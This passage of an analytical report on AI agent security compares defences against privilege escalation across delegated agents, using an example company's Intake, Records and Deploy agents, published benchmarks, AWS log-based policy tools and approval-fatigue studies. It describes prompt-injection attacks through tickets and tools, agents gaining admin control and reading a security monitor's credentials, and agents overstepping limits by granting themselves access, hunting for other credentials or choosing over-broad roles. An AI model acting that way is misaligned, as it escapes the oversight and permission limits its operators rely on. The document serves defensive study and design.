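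OpenAI has an inline safeguard as well, a model that reviews certain tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. With this many agents, "most" may not be enough. Suppose 700 agents each attempt one dangerous action and the reviewer blocks 95% of them:

actions that get through = 700 × 0.05 = 35

If one agent got past the reviewer, that could have been enough, because it could share what it obtained with all the others. Inline enforcement would have worked better if the channel had also been removed, because each agent would then have had to get past the reviewer by itself.

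The location of the check also matters, because agents gained administrator control of the package service and might have been able to disable a check inside it. By July 19, they had also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now argues that prevention, detection and mitigation should rely on independent controls, so that an attacker who defeats one does not gain control of the rest.

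### Including shared tools and channels in the search

A search that follows only role assumptions would have missed the important path in all three cases. A fuller drawing has nodes for tools, memory stores and shared services as well as roles, and an arrow from A to B in each of these situations:

- A can assume B's role.
- A can start B, or call B as a tool that runs under its own role.
- A can write something that B later reads, such as a message, a memory or a ticket.
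- B holds credentials that A can read.

Arrows for calls to tools and agents would show the AgentCore interpreter and the link between the two ServiceNow agents. Arrows for written text would show the shared memories and OpenAI's message channel, provided somebody recognised that agents could write to the package service.

These arrows show only possible influence, so the search will mark many harmless connections. If every agent reads and writes a common set of notes, each agent can influence all the others. The company cannot delete every connection without preventing the agents from working together, so it has to decide which to remove and which to keep and monitor.

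Removing a shared service, or giving each agent its own copy, can close all the paths through it at once. In principle, 1,200 agents that share one service have 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 paths between them, counting each direction separately. Blocking one method of leaving messages may leave all of those paths open through another method, as OpenAI discovered in July.

The drawing will still omit undiscovered flaws. A cautious administrator can allow for these by assuming that an agent may gain all the permissions of any service it can contact. OpenAI's new security design similarly allows for any individual service being compromised. Under the administrator's assumption, OpenAI's sandboxed agents had a path to the internet from the beginning, because the package service had one.

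This assumption would make most systems look unsafe if applied everywhere, so a company might reserve it for agents that can run arbitrary code or that read text from outsiders. Intake reads such text. Even if its only tool is the function that looks up a customer's bills, the company should limit that function's own role to the billing data. Otherwise, a flaw in the function could expose the rest of the customer database.

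## What controlled tests show about attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers have also tested defences on fixed sets of attacks and ordinary tasks. In these tests, a fixed list of permitted tools or destinations often stops about as many attacks as a monitor that checks every action in detail. The monitor does better when an attack misuses a tool or destination that the list has to permit.

Most of the tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and a task completion rate, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes. A system that refused every action would stop all attacks but complete no tasks, so neither rate means much without the other.

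### Five defences on the same tasks

*DelegateGuard* contains the most direct comparison. It uses five office workflows in which one agent delegates work to another: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing notes about customers. Each workflow has one legitimate destination for its data, such as the user or an internal calendar. Attacks arrive through a tool's output, shared memory or another agent's message. Scripted agents ran each workflow with and without an attack, in three arrangements of agents, for a total of 450 runs under five defences:

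- No restrictions.
- A static allowlist, which permits an action if its destination is on the workflow's fixed list.
- Information-flow labels, which let data go only to destinations with clearance for that category of data.
- An output monitor, which blocks any message that contains the secret. The secret included a planted marker, so this monitor had an easier job than it would have in practice.
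- The six conditions of the study's own monitor.

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 73% | 100% |
| Static allowlist | 20% | 100% |
| Information-flow labels | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| *DelegateGuard* | 20% | 100% |

The allowlist, the closest equivalent to static removal, did as well as the far more detailed monitor. The output monitor stopped every leak but also blocked most legitimate messages, because those messages contained the same confidential data.

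The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of workflows. The study's monitor permitted leaks in every attacked code-review run, which made up a fifth of all attacked runs, and in no others. In code review, the legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read. In a further test on three more workflows with publicly visible destinations, the monitor let through 36 of 84 attacks. Intake also writes to outsiders, so the code-review result is a better guide to its risk than the overall rate.

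The allowlist did worse than the study's monitor in two sets of five tests, permitting all ten attempts to send data that the monitor refused. In one set, a worker agent tried to send the task's data after the user's task had been cancelled. The allowlist permitted this because the destination was still on the list. In the other set, a worker tried to send the wrong category of data to a permitted destination.

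A company can close part of this gap without such a monitor by revoking an agent's sessions when it cancels a task and by limiting Intake to the function that returns only the ticket sender's bills. The allowlist in the test included neither measure.

The study also tested a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 90 multi-turn runs. Half of the runs contained an attack, and the model proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without restrictions and in 9 of the 45 with the monitor. The agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. In one attack, the model retried a forbidden transmission after the monitor had blocked it, and the monitor blocked it again.

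This experiment had no allowlist for comparison, so the fall from 0.844 to 0.20 does not show that the extra checks were necessary. All nine leaks again came from code review, and the scripted runs suggest that an allowlist would have done about as well. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model, and it proposed actions in a fixed format that the monitor could easily read.

The monitor correctly handled all 517,401 messages in a public archive of Enron company emails, but it decided from labels and destinations without reading the text. This is the least informative result in the study, and *DelegateGuard* presents it only as a check that the software works at that scale.

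### Attacks that need one action and attacks that need two

Muruaga tested his rules on InjecAgent, a public benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. In 544 cases, the attacker wants to steal data by reading it and then sending it out. In the other 510, the attacker wants to do direct harm, such as making a payment. Muruaga calculated which actions his rules would refuse without running a model. He assumed that the agent would obey every malicious instruction, so the attack success rate without a defence is 100% by assumption.

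| Rules | Data theft succeeds | Direct harm succeeds | All attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full list of prohibited combinations | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| Same list with one pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |

Many of the direct attacks need only one permitted action, so rules about combinations of actions can't stop them. Leaving out one pair let through more direct attacks and more thefts.

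Mistakes in classifying tools can have a similar effect. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rules blocked all 200 attacks meant to disrupt a system but only 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The 60 that succeeded used two kinds of tool that send data out of the system. Muruaga's classifier had classified these tools as ones that write data, so the rule against reading data and then sending it out did not apply.

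### Attacks on a compromised model

Muruaga also tested the rules with live agents on AgentDojo. To simulate a model under an attacker's control, he inserted the attack's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in each run, across 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

| Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the area of work | 0% |
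| Deleting files, emails or users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing or creating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the rules. In 14, the malicious action was of the same type as the user's task. For example, an attacker might add a calendar entry while the agent is doing legitimate work that also involves writing. The other four involved reading and then deleting, which the list did not prohibit. A ticket that makes Intake change the wrong customer's address would resemble the 14, because changing addresses can be part of Intake's job.

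This is a harder test than seeing whether a model can be tricked, but the simulated attacker attacks at a set point and doesn't adapt to refusals. In a separate test, Muruaga tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the rules, and the system blocked 23. The one that succeeded split a theft across two sessions, a gap Muruaga acknowledges. He designed these attacks himself, and an outside team might have found others.

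### Tasks lost to the checks

Muruaga ran 949 combinations of tasks and attacks with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted how many of the users' tasks the agent completed. In the strict setting, the system refused every action that required approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved actions that had passed all the other checks.

| Area of work (combinations) | No defence | Strict | Interactive |
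|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (560) | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking (144) | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel (140) | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging (105) | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Without a defence, the agent completed about 84% of tasks overall. The checks reduced completion by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one, or roughly one in six and one in ten fewer completed tasks, respectively.

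If Intake lost one lookup in ten, about 90 a month would fail. That is far better than losing all 900 by removing the path to Records, but much worse than losing the two production changes by removing the path to Deploy. Intake's lookups are more uniform than AgentDojo's tasks, so the real loss might be smaller. But an employee would take time and sometimes hesitate, which the simulated approver never did.

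Each area of work also needed its own rules. For the 32 office tools, Muruaga defined 8 types of action, 7 prohibited pairs and 8 longer prohibited sequences. For the 11 messaging tools, he defined 6 types of action, 3 prohibited pairs and 2 longer prohibited sequences. These numbers are manageable, but he did not measure how long the rules took to write. He also corrected faulty rules before the final runs, whereas a company might discover such faults only when legitimate work failed.

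### How far a compromised sub-agent can reach

*Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, assumes that an attacker has taken over a sub-agent and directly measures how many actions that sub-agent could perform. The modeled environment has 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. Over 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent with its parent's broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions, while one with a credential limited to its own subtask could perform an average of 1.5.

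The reduction is this large because the scenarios gave each sub-agent a tiny task in a large environment. The study puts more weight on the finding that a limited credential allows the same reach no matter how many tools the company adds.

The comparison also leaves out a fixed role designed for the sub-agent's job, which would presumably allow more than 1.5 actions and far fewer than 8,100. The result is good evidence against passing on a broad credential, as when Intake assumes the whole Records role. It doesn't show how much a company would gain by moving from narrow fixed roles to credentials for each task.

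The study also checked whether four common ways of building agents provide eight protections by default, including narrowing authority at each hand-over and making decisions outside the model. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol. The three frameworks provided none of the protections. The protocol partly covered several, for instance by tying each token to one server, but it had no rule for narrowing authority between agents. A company using these products therefore has to add its own restrictions, whichever of the three designs it prefers.

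Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They tested a separate, unreleased program of about 160 lines, without a live model. The program blocked 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but all of these tests were the researchers' own.

### Fixed tool lists and changing policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed lists with policies that change as an agent works. A language model wrote a policy from the user's request and proposed changes as the agent learned more, and ordinary software determined whether each change narrowed or widened the policy. With GPT-4o, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded under this method, compared with 39.9% without it. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate was 3.9% instead of 70.3%. Task completion stayed about the same. The tests used a deliberately unfavourable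 setting in which the system approved every widening automatically.

A policy fixed at the start of each task gave strong protection, because many requests make clear which tools the agent will need. Letting the policy change during the task improved both security and task completion. The safest automatic setting refused every change that widened the policy. Human review brought attack success down to 0%, assuming the reviewer was careful about security. The reviewer would have had little to do, because only 6% of changes widened the policy.

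Muruaga ran an earlier version of this system with handwritten policies and compared it with his own. On the parts of AgentDojo where he could compare them, neither let an attack through, and their task completion differed by less than two percentage points in banking and office work. Which of these two kinds of detailed policy is used may therefore matter less than whether the policy is good.

A simpler defence uses a language model to choose the tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. Researchers disagree about how well it works. Shi and colleagues found that it stopped fewer attacks than their system and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it permits or removes a whole tool without considering the tool's inputs. Shavit found that it reduced the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the completion of ordinary tasks. Both evaluations ran GPT-4o on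 AgentDojo but used different versions of the model, which might explain some of the difference.

Shavit's audit reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged something in 40% of ordinary tasks. The tool list provided most of the protection, and the rules about call order caused the most disruption. A milder version dropped those rules and let agents read the user's own data freely. It had an attack success rate of 4.3% and blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks.

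The 4.3% figure applies only if the system withholds every call it flags, but the 8.8% figure counts only tasks with a call that it blocks outright. If the system also withheld flagged calls, it would interrupt 27.6% of ordinary tasks. Having a reasoning model review the flagged calls reduced this to 21.1%, and the reviewer released none of the harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. All these figures come from replaying old logs, so they don't measure whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task.

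Tool lists do much worse when attacks misuse a permitted tool. *ToolFence* (2026) reports a test in which checking only which tool the agent used stopped 31 of 285 unauthorised actions. Most of the others used a permitted tool in the wrong way, for example with a different input or at the wrong stage of the task. The researchers chose this mixture of attacks, so the result doesn't show how common such misuse is, but it explains how a tool list can do very well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

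The same distinction applies to the two attacks on the example company. A fixed list works well against an attack that reaches Deploy, because Intake never needs that path. When a ticket requests another customer's bill, the company has to check the inputs, because the attack uses a path that Intake needs every day.

Fixed rules also work poorly for agents that write software, because these agents do such varied tasks. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested 340 attacks on such an agent. In one, a tool described as validating a code change also deletes a system file containing password data. A set of fixed rules missed the deletion and blocked seven harmless calls.

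Joos and Pradel's system intercepts each request that a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to delete a file. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle the common requests, and a language model judges the rest. The system cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed 72.94% of tasks with it, compared with 71.47% without it. Five of the six alternatives they tested let through between 29% and 84% of attacks. The sixth stopped about as many as their system but completed only about 1% of tasks. Their system still let 36 of 340 attacks succeed, and each task took 47 seconds longer.

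### Tests with several agents

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test single agents, so they can't show what happens when one agent uses another's permissions. Shi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for a coordinator and six specialist agents, and their system stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But they applied one policy to the whole group, so the test doesn't measure whether authority narrows when one agent delegates to another. At the company in the example, Intake, Records and Deploy would share one set of permissions for each task.

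In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested SEAgent, which traces how information moves between agents and tools. SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0% and stopped every attack on InjecAgent. One of its rules blocks an agent from taking a sensitive action after reading unverified text from outside. If the company applied that rule to tickets, it would protect production, but it might prevent Intake from changing a customer's address when the customer asks.

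The researchers measured the effect on ordinary work using a different benchmark, API-Bank, where the system raised two false alarms. The results therefore don't show how much ordinary work the rules would have blocked in the tests where they stopped every attack.

Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they relied on a demonstration. A web-search agent with hidden instructions asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traced the request back to the unverified search agent and refused it. They also ran travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents, but with policy enforcement switched off, so the success rates don't measure how often the rules would block legitimate delegation.

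Muruaga ran 99 scripted delegation chains with two to eight hand-overs, and every one had the expected outcome. This confirms that the program follows its rules, but an attacker may do things that the rules don't anticipate. Of these studies, only *DelegateGuard* compares a static list with a dynamic monitor on work that agents delegate to one another.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

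Without a defence, the share of attacks that succeed varies widely between tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, in two modes, with 500 attacks per model in each mode. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agents decided one step at a time and 79.05% when they planned first. Muruaga cites a public competition in which the rates for 13 leading models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. No attack succeeded in Shavit's small live trial.

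These differences probably reflect the attacks and the tasks as much as the models. A defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 1% in one test is not necessarily better than one that cuts it from 84% to 20% in another. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, so the tie between the allowlist and the detailed monitor deserves more weight than the headline reductions.

### Detection without blocking

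None of these tests evaluates detection alone, where a person reads alerts and acts on them, on the same tasks as the other designs. The output monitor in *DelegateGuard* blocks messages before they leave, so it is a form of inline enforcement. Shavit's attack success rates likewise assume that the system withholds flagged calls.

Joos and Pradel come closest to testing detection. One of the systems they compared, AgentSentinel, monitors events on the computer and stops the process behind any event it classifies as harmful. In the attack with the false validation tool, it correctly identified the deletion, but only after the password file was gone. Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker could split a larger attack into small steps that each finish before the system reacts.

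AgentSentinel responds automatically, and the test doesn't include a person reading alerts or restoring a deleted file from a backup. A fair test of detection would run the same attacks and record when each alert arrives and when someone acts on it. It would then measure the harm that remains after the company has restored what it can.

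## Can the permissions agents need be known in advance?

An administrator can usually predict most of the permissions that an agent with a fixed workflow needs. Rare needs, such as an emergency change to production, are harder to predict and are often missing from past logs. Static removal blocks a legitimate task whenever an administrator deletes a path that the task requires, so it disrupts less work when these predictions are accurate.

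### Fixed workflows and open-ended agents

Agents can finish a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting their permissions, as Michael Scott, security chief of the software company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. An agent might also create another agent to do part of the work. Apelblat's case for monitoring relies on the same unpredictability.

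An agent may take an unexpected step that requires a permission it doesn't need for its job. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had predicted this, but the assistant could have done its job without permission to grant access.

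Shavit found that a model's plan omitted a necessary tool in at least 15% of tasks. This finding is more relevant because the agent did need those tools. However, each plan covered a single task, and a role that covers a whole job may include the missing tool because other tasks need it.

Many deployed agents also have little freedom to act unexpectedly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of developers of 86 deployed systems. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

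Pan and colleagues collected these figures between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and caution against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some agents now work for much longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes leaving its coding agent to run for hours. The teams in the study chose fixed workflows largely to make their agents more reliable, but a company can also choose them to make permissions predictable.

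When ordinary code makes the requests, software can work out the needed permissions from that code. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents an AWS tool that finds each call to AWS in a program and looks up the permissions that call requires. The tool also adds permissions for other services the call involves. For example, a program that uploads a file to encrypted storage may need permission to generate an encryption key, even though its code never mentions one. The generated policies were sufficient for 9 of 10 test applications and for 11 of 12 parts of a chatbot.

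This method would suit Intake if its only tool were a fixed function for looking up bills, but it would not suit an agent that writes its own commands, because those commands don't exist when the policy generator reads the code. The generator also doesn't specify the exact resources. If the code assumes a role, the administrator would presumably have to restrict the generated policy to the Records role.

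### Generating a policy from past logs

AWS can also draft a policy from a role's past activity, using a service called IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the process works as follows:

1. The administrator chooses a role, such as Records, and a period of up to 90 days.
2. Access Analyzer reads the CloudTrail logs for that period and identifies the services and actions that the role used.
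3. It drafts a policy that allows them. For some services it can't identify the individual actions, so the administrator adds those.
4. The administrator replaces placeholders with specific resources, such as the customer table, and adds any conditions.
5. The administrator attaches the new policy to the role and removes the old, broader one.

The draft can omit permissions that the role used. Access Analyzer does not identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file. The draft also omits permission to hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail does not track that action. It may also include unneeded permissions, since Access Analyzer reviews requests that AWS refused as well as those it allowed.

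The new policy may not close a delegation path either, because Deploy's trust policy alone can give Records access. The administrator has to edit the trust policy too.

### Rare uses that the log misses

If agents use a path independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a log contains no use of it is:

P(no use in the log) = e^(−average uses per day × days in the log)

Records assumes the Deploy role about twice a month, so a 30-day log contains two uses on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−2), or about 14%. If agents use a path once a year, a 90-day log contains 90/365 ≈ 0.25 uses on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 78%.

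| How often agents use the path | Missing from a 7-day log | 15-day log | 30-day log | 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times a month | almost never | almost never | almost never | almost never |
| Twice a month | 63% | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Once a year | 98% | 96% | 92% | 78% |

AWS advises choosing the shortest possible period because that makes policy generation faster. The tutorial in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* uses seven days, and an example on AWS's security blog uses 15. A seven-day period is long enough to record Intake's use of Records, but more often than not it would miss the path from Records to Deploy.

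The log has to cover about three times the average gap between uses to have a 95% chance of including at least one use. That is 45 days for the path from Records to Deploy, but three years for a path that agents use once a year. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*, customers cannot raise the 90-day limit, and each analysis can cover at most 25 GB of logs.

Real uses are rarely independent. Any 90-day log will include a monthly job, but one from March to May will miss a year-end job. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) notes that log-based methods miss code that did not run during the logging period. The administrator should therefore ask the role's owners about seasonal and emergency work before deleting a path.

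Logs are a better guide to routine work. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool developed at AWS that narrows an existing policy but keeps its structure. The tool chooses the least permissive policy that allows every request in the log and nothing that the old policy refused. In one example, teaching assistants are allowed to open anything in a course's storage, but in the log they open files only in the autumn folder. The new policy allows them to open any file in that folder, including files that nobody has opened yet.

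The narrowed policies allowed all the requests that the researchers had held back for testing. This is good evidence that such policies don't block routine work, but little evidence about a path that nobody used while the log was running.

### Misuse that the log records as need

D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because developers often run an application in a trial mode before opening it to users. Intake's log would be less trustworthy if it came from normal operation, when strangers write the tickets. If a malicious ticket made Intake assume Records and then Deploy, and nobody noticed, a policy generated from the Records log would include production access among the permissions Records needs.

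The resulting policy could therefore keep a path that only an attacker used and remove one that the company needs once a year. Running Intake on test tickets while collecting the log would make it less likely that the policy keeps an attacker's path, but the tests would have to include the rare cases.

### What people do when a path is missing

Administrators may respond to an access error by granting more access, a habit that AWS warns against. Xu, Naing and colleagues studied the problem in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (2017) because anecdotal evidence suggested that administrators often grant too much access. Filieri and colleagues describe developers who attach a policy with full administrator access and postpone narrowing it indefinitely.

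Agents can also choose broader permissions than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and Anthropic's automated check caught the mismatch. In another example, which Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Removing a delegation path is therefore less effective if the agent can find other credentials.

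People can also do the missing step by hand. If each of Intake's 900 lookups takes an employee three minutes, that is 45 hours of work a month. The employee may also have broader permissions than Records. If they paste a ticket's instructions into another system without reading them carefully, the attacker's request still gets through.

A third response is to give the first agent the permissions directly. Suppose the administrator deletes the path from Intake to Records, the lookups fail, and a colleague copies the Records permissions into Intake's own role:

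Intake's standing permissions before = P(Intake)

Intake's standing permissions after = P(Intake) ∪ P(Records)

Previously, Intake had the Records permissions only during a Records session. If each of the 900 sessions lasted 15 minutes and none overlapped, that was 225 hours a month. Now Intake has them for all 720 hours of the month. The company also no longer gets a log entry for each role assumption and can no longer attach a session policy to it. Intake can no longer reach production if Deploy's trust policy names only Records. The number of roles Intake can reach would then fall from three to one, but that count doesn't include the increase in its standing access.

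The same repair is more dangerous one step further along the chain of roles. Suppose the administrator removes the path from Records to Deploy, and someone restores the two monthly changes by adding production permissions to the Records role. Intake still assumes that role 900 times a month, and each of those sessions can now change production. An attacker no longer needs to assume Deploy, so an alert on that action will never trigger.

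### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access gives an agent a permission when it needs it and withdraws the permission afterwards. AWS recommends it for elevated permissions, with automatic revocation when the operation finishes or the session expires. An administrator then only has to decide which permissions an agent may request, without predicting when it will need them. If a path is missing from the log, the agent has to wait for approval, but the task doesn't have to fail.

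Biometric Update's article describes a detailed design through the example of Emily, an employee who wants to view a dashboard. She confirms exactly what the agent will submit. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This authority works once and expires if unused. A designated person approves the request, and a separate service grants the access, using the approved record and ignoring anything the agent writes. If the agent tries to grant the access itself, the dashboard application refuses.

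At the example company, Records could request a change to a named production file, and an engineer's approval could open the path to Deploy for 15 minutes. With two changes a month, the path would be open for 30 minutes of the month's 720 hours.

If the request service approved everything automatically, it would be another delegation path. An attacker who got Records to request access would receive it, and 15 minutes is long enough to replace a file. The protection comes from the engineer's decision, so an urgent fix may have to wait until the engineer or a backup approver is available. A person reviewing 900 lookups a month would delay the work, so software would have to decide most of them.

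### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it had earlier reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

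The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also arguing that its automated check should be the default. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they receive too many requests.

People who tire of approving requests one by one can end up granting permanent access. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options widen what a system trusts without drawing attention to the change.

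The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, a prompt may show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

Writing rules in advance did not solve the problem of agent overreach in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

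| How participants controlled the agent | Average prompts | Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Decided only what a model referred to them | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Their rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce total time. Yan added some participants directly to the rule-writing group late in the study, so the groups were not fully random. The unrequested actions were not attacks, and some users may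 have welcomed them.

A company might instead try to learn its rules from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. People's decisions varied with the task, the risk and time pressure. Like access logs, a history of approvals records what people allowed, which may differ from what the work required.

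Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes. But its testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping the number of prompts low is not enough to make review reliable. An engineer who approves Records' production changes should see both the proposed change to the file and the ticket or maintenance task that led to it.

### Who bears the cost

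Each design gives the recurring work to different people.

| Design | Who does most of the extra work | What makes the work grow | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static removal | Users whose tasks stop, or employees who take over | Legitimate uses of the deleted path | 2 production changes or 900 lookups a month |
| Detection | Security staff | Uses of the path and the false-alarm rate | About 9 false alerts a month at a 1% rate |
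| Inline enforcement | Policy authors | New tools, tasks and destinations | Rules for each agent's actions |
| Human approval | Approvers | Requests that need a decision | 2 or 900 prompts a month |

Users also lose work when inline enforcement blocks a legitimate action, as the task losses in Muruaga's tests show. Policy authors have to keep working on their rules after writing the first ones. AWS, for example, has more than 20,000 distinct permissions and added 1,760 operations in 2025, according to Filieri and colleagues. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) notes that even experienced administrators find it hard to write policies that grant only necessary permissions.

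Whoever chooses the design may underestimate the problems it causes for other people. A security team that deletes the path from Intake to Records avoids nine false alerts, but support staff take on 45 hours of lookups. A developer who gives Intake a broad role avoids access errors, but the security team has to investigate if an attacker uses that role. This may explain why reactive grants last so long, since the person who gets the error benefits from the extra access at once, while any harm usually comes later, to someone else.

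The company can compare the options more easily by measuring all the work in hours. If investigating a false alert takes 20 minutes, the nine alerts on the path to Records take three hours a month, compared with 45 hours for doing the lookups by hand. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to make each production change, removing the path to Deploy adds one hour of work a month. These figures leave out the damage from an attack, which could easily outweigh years of staff time.

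## Who can be shown to have done what

After an incident, the company also has to establish what happened. Suppose somebody replaced a file on the live site on March 3. An auditor may want proof that Intake could not have done it, which comes from the configuration and its history, and a record of who did, which comes from logs.

| Design | Proof that an agent could not have acted | Record of what it did |
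|---|---|---|
| Static removal | The policies in force at the time | Ordinary logs for the paths that remain |
| Detection | None for the paths left open | Logs of each use, if logging covers that kind of action |
| Inline enforcement | The monitor's rules, if no action could bypass the monitor | Each request and decision, including refusals |

If the company monitors the delegation path instead of removing it, the auditor can only look for signs that Intake used it. A missing log entry is weak evidence that Intake didn't, because the company may not have logged that kind of action. Removing the path gives stronger evidence that Intake didn't use it.

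But the auditor has to show that the path was closed on March 3, and the policies may have changed since then. CloudTrail logs every request to IAM, so the auditor can start from today's policies and reverse each change made since. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* explains that to keep an ongoing record, customers need to set up a "trail", which continuously delivers log files to storage. Without one, they can view only the most recent events. A company with no trail may therefore be unable to prove what Intake could do a year ago, even if its policies were strict. The auditor also has to rule out Deploy credentials that somebody obtained just before the path closed, and any route through messages or tools.

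### Following one action through CloudTrail

Suppose both paths were open on March 3, and ticket 4812 led Intake to assume the Records role, then the Deploy role, and replace the file. The live site serves its files from AWS storage, and the company has turned on CloudTrail's logging of changes to stored files, which is off by default. The log then contains three relevant entries.

| | Intake assumes Records | Intake, as Records, assumes Deploy | Intake, as Deploy, replaces the file |
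|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:00 | 10:01 | 10:02 |
| Role of the caller | Intake | Records | Deploy |
| Caller's access key ID | A | B | C |
| New access key ID in AWS's response | B | C | none |
| Source identity | intake-4812 | intake-4812 | intake-4812 |

The entry for the file change identifies only the Deploy role and its session. An auditor who stopped there might blame the Deploy agent, which may not even have been running. Without a source identity, the auditor has to work backwards:

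1. The file change used key C, so the auditor searches for the AssumeRole response that contained key C.
2. That request came from a Records session using key B, so the auditor searches for the response that contained key B.
3. That request came from Intake's own session, where the chain of roles begins.

This search depends on the new key's ID, which CloudTrail records as part of AWS's response to an AssumeRole request. CloudTrail classes AssumeRole as read-only and normally leaves the response out of entries for read-only requests, but it makes an exception for this one. Matching keys used to take a lot of work. AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* describes administrators building a system of several programs, a notification service and a database to do it.

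If Deploy is in a separate AWS account, the auditor needs the logs of both accounts. AWS does not log refused cross-account requests in the target account, so Deploy's log would not include an attacker's failed attempts to assume the role.

### Sharing a role or a session name

Suppose the company adds a Refunds agent and runs it under Intake's role. The log then shows the same role for both agents. The session name, which the caller chooses when it assumes a role, can still distinguish them, and an administrator can write a trust policy that requires a particular name. If both agents use the session name "support", though, the auditor can see that two sessions had different keys but not which agent held which key. The network address might help if the agents run on different machines.

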